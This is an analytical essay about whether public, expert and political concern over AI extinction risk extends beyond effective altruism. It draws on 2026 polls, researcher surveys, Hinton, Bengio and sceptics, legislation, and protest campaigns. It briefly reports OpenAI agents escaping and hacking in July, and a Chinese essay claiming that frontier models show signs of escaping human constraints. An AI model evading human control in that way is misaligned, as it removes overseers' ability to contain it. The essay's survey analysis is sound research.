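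*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers, rejects two popular responses to the rise of AI safety: letting effective altruism fade away and returning to global health and animal welfare. It proposes instead that members work on a wider set of problems that advanced AI could cause, including its use to manipulate people, the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings, and the concentration of power among a few people. Research on the concentration of power will have to cover Anthropic, whose seven founders control most of its votes, and may well be funded by grants paid for with Anthropic shares.

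## Whether the concern is shared outside these circles

In September 2026, 63% of Americans told pollsters there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. About three months earlier, only 6% of American voters had named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who fear AI can cite the first figure as evidence that the country agrees with them, and their critics can cite the second in reply. Which figure is relevant to the movement's claim to represent the public depends on whether it is claiming that other people see a danger or that they want it made the top priority.

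### How many Americans see a danger

*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a poll for Politico in which 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Kamala Harris's voters were more worried than Trump's, but 60% of Trump's voters also saw at least a moderate risk.

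The figure depends heavily on people who answered "moderate", since only 37% chose one of the two stronger answers. The timing may also have raised it. Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before the poll began, and Trump called the danger a hoax while it was under way. The 17% is also hard to take literally. If one adult in six thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the November protest outside Anthropic's offices should have drawn far more than a hundred or so people. Many of the 17% probably just dislike AI and picked the strongest answer available.

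Other pollsters got very different figures by asking different questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat and still think it unlikely. In March, 41% had told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. YouGov did not specify AI, and it asked before OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

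In YouGov's poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, almost the same share as among everyone else. This gives no sign that familiarity with the industry makes people afraid, though the comparison is rough because most of these respondents have probably never worked on AI.

Many Americans were worried about AI well before the movement started campaigning. In Monmouth University polls, 44% were worried in 2015 that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and 55% were in January 2023, two months before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that by May 2023, 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. Politico's figure three years later was similar, although the questions differed.

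The total may have hidden a political shift. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain the difference. Trump's alliance with most of the AI industry probably gave liberals another reason to distrust it.

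### Worry and priority

The magazine The Argument asked the same people how likely they thought extinction from AI was and which two issues mattered most to them, so its poll is the best test of whether people who expect the risk also prioritize it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports the answers of 3,008 registered voters surveyed between May 29 and June 3. Extinction from AI seemed likely to 27% of them, while 6% named AI as a top issue. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up about 93% of those who thought it likely.

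Only about 2% of voters, then, both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly must have been thinking of something else, such as jobs.

| What Americans had to say about AI or technology | When in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | September | 63% |
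| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | March | 41% |
| Likely that AI makes humanity extinct | May–June | 27% |
| AI is one of my two top issues | May–June | 6% |

The headline "don't care" is unfair to these voters. Someone can expect a disaster and still rank the price of food higher, because food is a problem this month and politicians might do something about it. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The Argument polled before the July accident and the September warnings, so the 6% may have risen since.

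Even among people's worries about AI, extinction came last in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by the campaign group Seismic, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

### What people vote on

Jobs and electricity bills move Americans more. In June 2026, 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, as the Pew Research Center (2026) found. Another Politico poll asked what worried people most, and 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* also gives that poll's results on building a data centre nearby:

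- With no cost mentioned, 37% were in favour and 28% against.
- If it added $5 a month to their energy bill, 23% were in favour.
- If it added $50 a month, 12% were in favour.

A cost of five dollars a month removed more than a third of the support for AI data centres. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). Electricity costs were cited by 72% and water use by 64%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed and 21% in favour. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them.

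No comparable vote has taken place on superhuman AI, and most polls on slowing it down don't mention what people would give up. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question didn't mention any personal loss from a slowdown. Support would probably fall if it mentioned smaller pensions or delays to cancer drugs.

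Support for a pause in AI development falls when people get more options. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate one until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Politico made people choose between pausing and continuing for the sake of AI's benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. Most Americans would support a politician who promised slower development and stricter rules, but they might not support a complete stop.

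### Rich and poor countries

The fear that AI will destroy humanity is about as common in other rich countries. Politico also polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across these five countries and the United States, 55% to 65% rated this risk as at least moderate, and 45% to 51% wanted to slow AI development, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. On average, 12% thought the outcome almost certain, so Americans were a little more pessimistic than most.

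People in poorer countries are generally more hopeful about AI. Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative, and those in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil the most positive. In a 2026 survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff (2026).

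But people who are hopeful about AI can also fear it. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which covers 33 countries, reports that 40% of Generation Z in both India and the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious" in 2025, compared with 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, 34% in Kenya, 30% in Britain and 24% in Germany. The question was about dangers in general, so a young Kenyan may have been thinking of disinformation or low-paid data work. Still, concern about AI is not limited to rich people.

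Two surveys of 37 countries, published within a week of each other in September 2026, found optimism about AI alongside concern about its effect on jobs. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in Gallup's survey, more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 countries. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in the West. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in Pew's survey, more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth. The Gallup and Pew findings can both be true, since many people feel positive about AI even though they expect it to eliminate jobs.

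Many people in poor countries have also heard little about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to Futurism. Public First polled Americans online, and if it also polled Nigerians online, it mostly reached educated people in cities. Nobody, including effective altruists and critics who speak for the Global South, can say with much confidence what most Indians or Kenyans think about human extinction from AI.

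Public First's survey complicates The Argument's findings. Just over a third of its respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, and many said they were anxious about AI "taking control". People asked about the next five years apparently rank AI much higher than people asked what matters to them as voters now.

### What AI researchers think

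AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, and most have no visible tie to the movement. The best-known surveys of them come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that has received money from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, it contacted people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so at least half gave 5% or less while a minority gave very high numbers. The median was also 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys.

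Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and its connection to effective altruism. The connection is real, but the people who answered were ordinary conference authors. The low response rate is the bigger problem, because worried researchers may have been more willing to fill in the form. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the extreme case where nobody who ignored the email would have gone that high, the share among all those contacted would be

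0.15 × 38% ≈ 6% to 0.15 × 51% ≈ 8%

The true share is probably well above 6%, but even 6% of the researchers contacted would be more than a thousand people, far more than a small group in Berkeley could account for.

These estimates are imprecise, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers change with the framing. When one version of the 2023 question specified that people had lost control of AI, the median rose to 10%, even though extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Researchers evidently don't have a worked-out probability in mind, and 5% means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

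Researchers at University College London got a very different result when they asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries a different question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, and that the share was much the same in universities and companies. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of the 3,718 answers she coded, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

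Karanam correctly concludes that the researchers were not preoccupied with extinction. But their answers were so scattered that hardly any concern got a large share. Bias got 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, only slightly more than existential risk at 3.4%, and another 4.0% named the alignment and control of AI. The low figure for privacy doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about it. Like voters, they can also think extinction a serious possibility and still name something else first.

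Researchers outside the West also seem to take the idea of powerful AI seriously. In the 2016 survey, researchers from Asia gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 30 years, while those from North America gave an even chance within 74 years. The views of campaigners' audiences differ much more from those of the typical researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. They had chosen to attend, the question differed slightly, and AI had advanced since 2023, but their answers would still be a very misleading guide to expert opinion.

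### Hinton, Bengio and the sceptics

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both came to worry about AI risk from outside effective altruism, though they had heard the argument long before they accepted it. Hinton told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 that he didn't expect a superhuman machine before 2070, the New Yorker reported.

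Hinton changed his mind in early 2023 while trying to design computers that worked more like brains and used less power. He came to think that digital models might already have the better design, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it immediately, which people can't do. He had also seen Google's models explain why jokes were funny. In May he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

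Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades at least, but within a few months of using ChatGPT he thought it could be much closer. He has written that he knew about the dangers for years but looked the other way, and that researchers find it hard to think badly of their own work. He has also described worrying about his grandson's future.

Hinton and Bengio are good examples of people who were persuaded by evidence after the arguments alone had failed to move them. The movement's network played some part, because it had kept the arguments in circulation, and both men needed a theory of what might go wrong once they believed advanced AI was coming. But money cannot explain why they changed their minds. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, received money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy only in 2025, two years after he had publicly raised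 his concerns.

Hinton and Bengio are less pessimistic than many people closer to effective altruism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%, compared with 50% for Karnofsky, over 80% for Hendrycks and over 95% for Yudkowsky. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of work, puts it below 0.01%, so technical knowledge doesn't settle the question. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others include any permanent loss of control.

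Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the most developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did. Factories took decades to get much out of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give people time to find and fix problems. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little harm if people limit what it can access, and that companies have commercial reasons not to deploy systems they can't control.

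Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should prepare to withstand accidents and misuse, and should avoid restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, which would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' security. This conclusion seriously conflicts with the views of parts of the movement, and it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on adoption, such as lost jobs, and weaker for systems that act before anyone has adopted them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They could answer that the agents were doing ordinary hacking, which better security can stop. Surveys can't settle whether that will remain true of more capable agents, a question close to the centre of the dispute.

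### Washington, Beijing and Rome

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Other Democrats want less restrictive measures. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

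Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley that February, according to Transformer. The bill's aim is close to what they want, so the meeting may well have influenced it. But Sanders had spent decades attacking unaccountable billionaires, and he did not need MIRI to see AI companies as a new example.

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay warning about AI risk, and the Party is even harder to describe as a branch of effective altruism. The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to I. J. Good, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese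 outlet. Party officials have their own reasons for wanting control over a powerful technology, and one essay doesn't show what they will do or what ordinary Chinese people think. GlobeScan found that young people in China were far less anxious about AI than young Americans.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump, who had called the danger of AI a hoax two months before, said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

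Religious leaders have raised different concerns. Pope Leo set up a commission on AI because he feared that people would become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts", in the words of a headline carried with ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. That worry is about human dignity and would remain even if AI were perfectly safe, but it can support some of the same policies as concern about AI risk. In October 2025, Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. So did Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The proposed ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". Making the public's agreement a condition is an unusual concession to critics of the representation claim.

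### Attempts to build a broader campaign

For years, most people in AI safety preferred to talk to officials and executives in private. They feared that publicity would start a race, and thought the public had little to add. By 2026 many had changed their minds. Soares toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had written with Yudkowsky, and spoke at a protest in San Francisco that March. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white. One demand was that each AI company commit to pausing if all the others did.

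John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, wants to recruit people who worry about their children, their jobs or the data centre behind the school. He told Transformer that his own main concern was extinction, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for Humans First, thinks the problems with jobs and surveillance that people protest about have a single cause, which is that a few billionaires have too much power. Another group trains YouTube and TikTok creators to explain the risks.

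Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this is a mistake because a campaign that takes up everybody's grievances may produce laws on child safety and data centres but none on catastrophic risk. It could also waste the field's main assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. The polls on jobs and bills suggest he has reason to worry. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. This also seems right, and the private approach had already failed in California and Washington.

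A mass campaign also risks encouraging violence. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to close them. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack.

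Small gatherings in the Bay Area continued much as before, even after the events of September. In October, a couple of dozen people met for a picnic in a San Francisco park that the organiser chose because it lay between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes one guest who had turned down nearly $200,000 a year at Amazon for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. By contrast, most people who tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity have not changed anything in their lives because of it.

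### How much of this the network caused

The movement did not create the basic fear, which nearly half of Americans already had in 2015. Films about murderous machines had reached many more people than LessWrong. The movement probably had more effect on what happened next, because its organisations wrote the 2023 statements, supplied the experts and kept a set of proposals ready. Without them, ChatGPT and the July accident would still have frightened people, but governments might have taken longer to set up institutes that test models for catastrophic risks, and Sanders might have written a bill about jobs.

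Attacks on effective altruism by Trump's officials may also have increased hostility to AI. Nolan and Forlini suggest that this hostility grew after the attacks began, and cite the 63% in Politico's poll. But that poll can't be evidence for this, because it ended the day before the Pentagon posted its picture of Trump. YouGov's figures fit the idea better, but liberals could have become more worried at any point in the three years they cover, and the attacks came at the very end.

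The public has also not simply adopted the network's views. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own, the danger that alignment researchers have mostly worked on. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, presumably including those who issue the warnings. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

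Even if the network had persuaded every one of them, the concern could still be their own. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer got the idea, directly or indirectly, from a few epidemiologists in the 1950s, and nobody thinks the belief belongs to the epidemiologists. People learn about almost all distant or technical dangers this way. A belief is reasonably their own if they have heard the other side, were free to reject the belief, and were persuaded by people who were honest about who they were and what they wanted. Americans have certainly heard the other side, since their president put it to them repeatedly, and a majority of his own voters still told Politico that they saw a risk.

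Honesty is the harder condition to meet for a campaign that recruits people through other issues. Sherman is open about his aims, at least in interviews, but someone who joins because of jobs may never read those interviews. If a woman signs a petition against a data centre because of her electricity bill, a campaigner who counts her as an opponent of superintelligence is speaking for her without asking whether she agrees.
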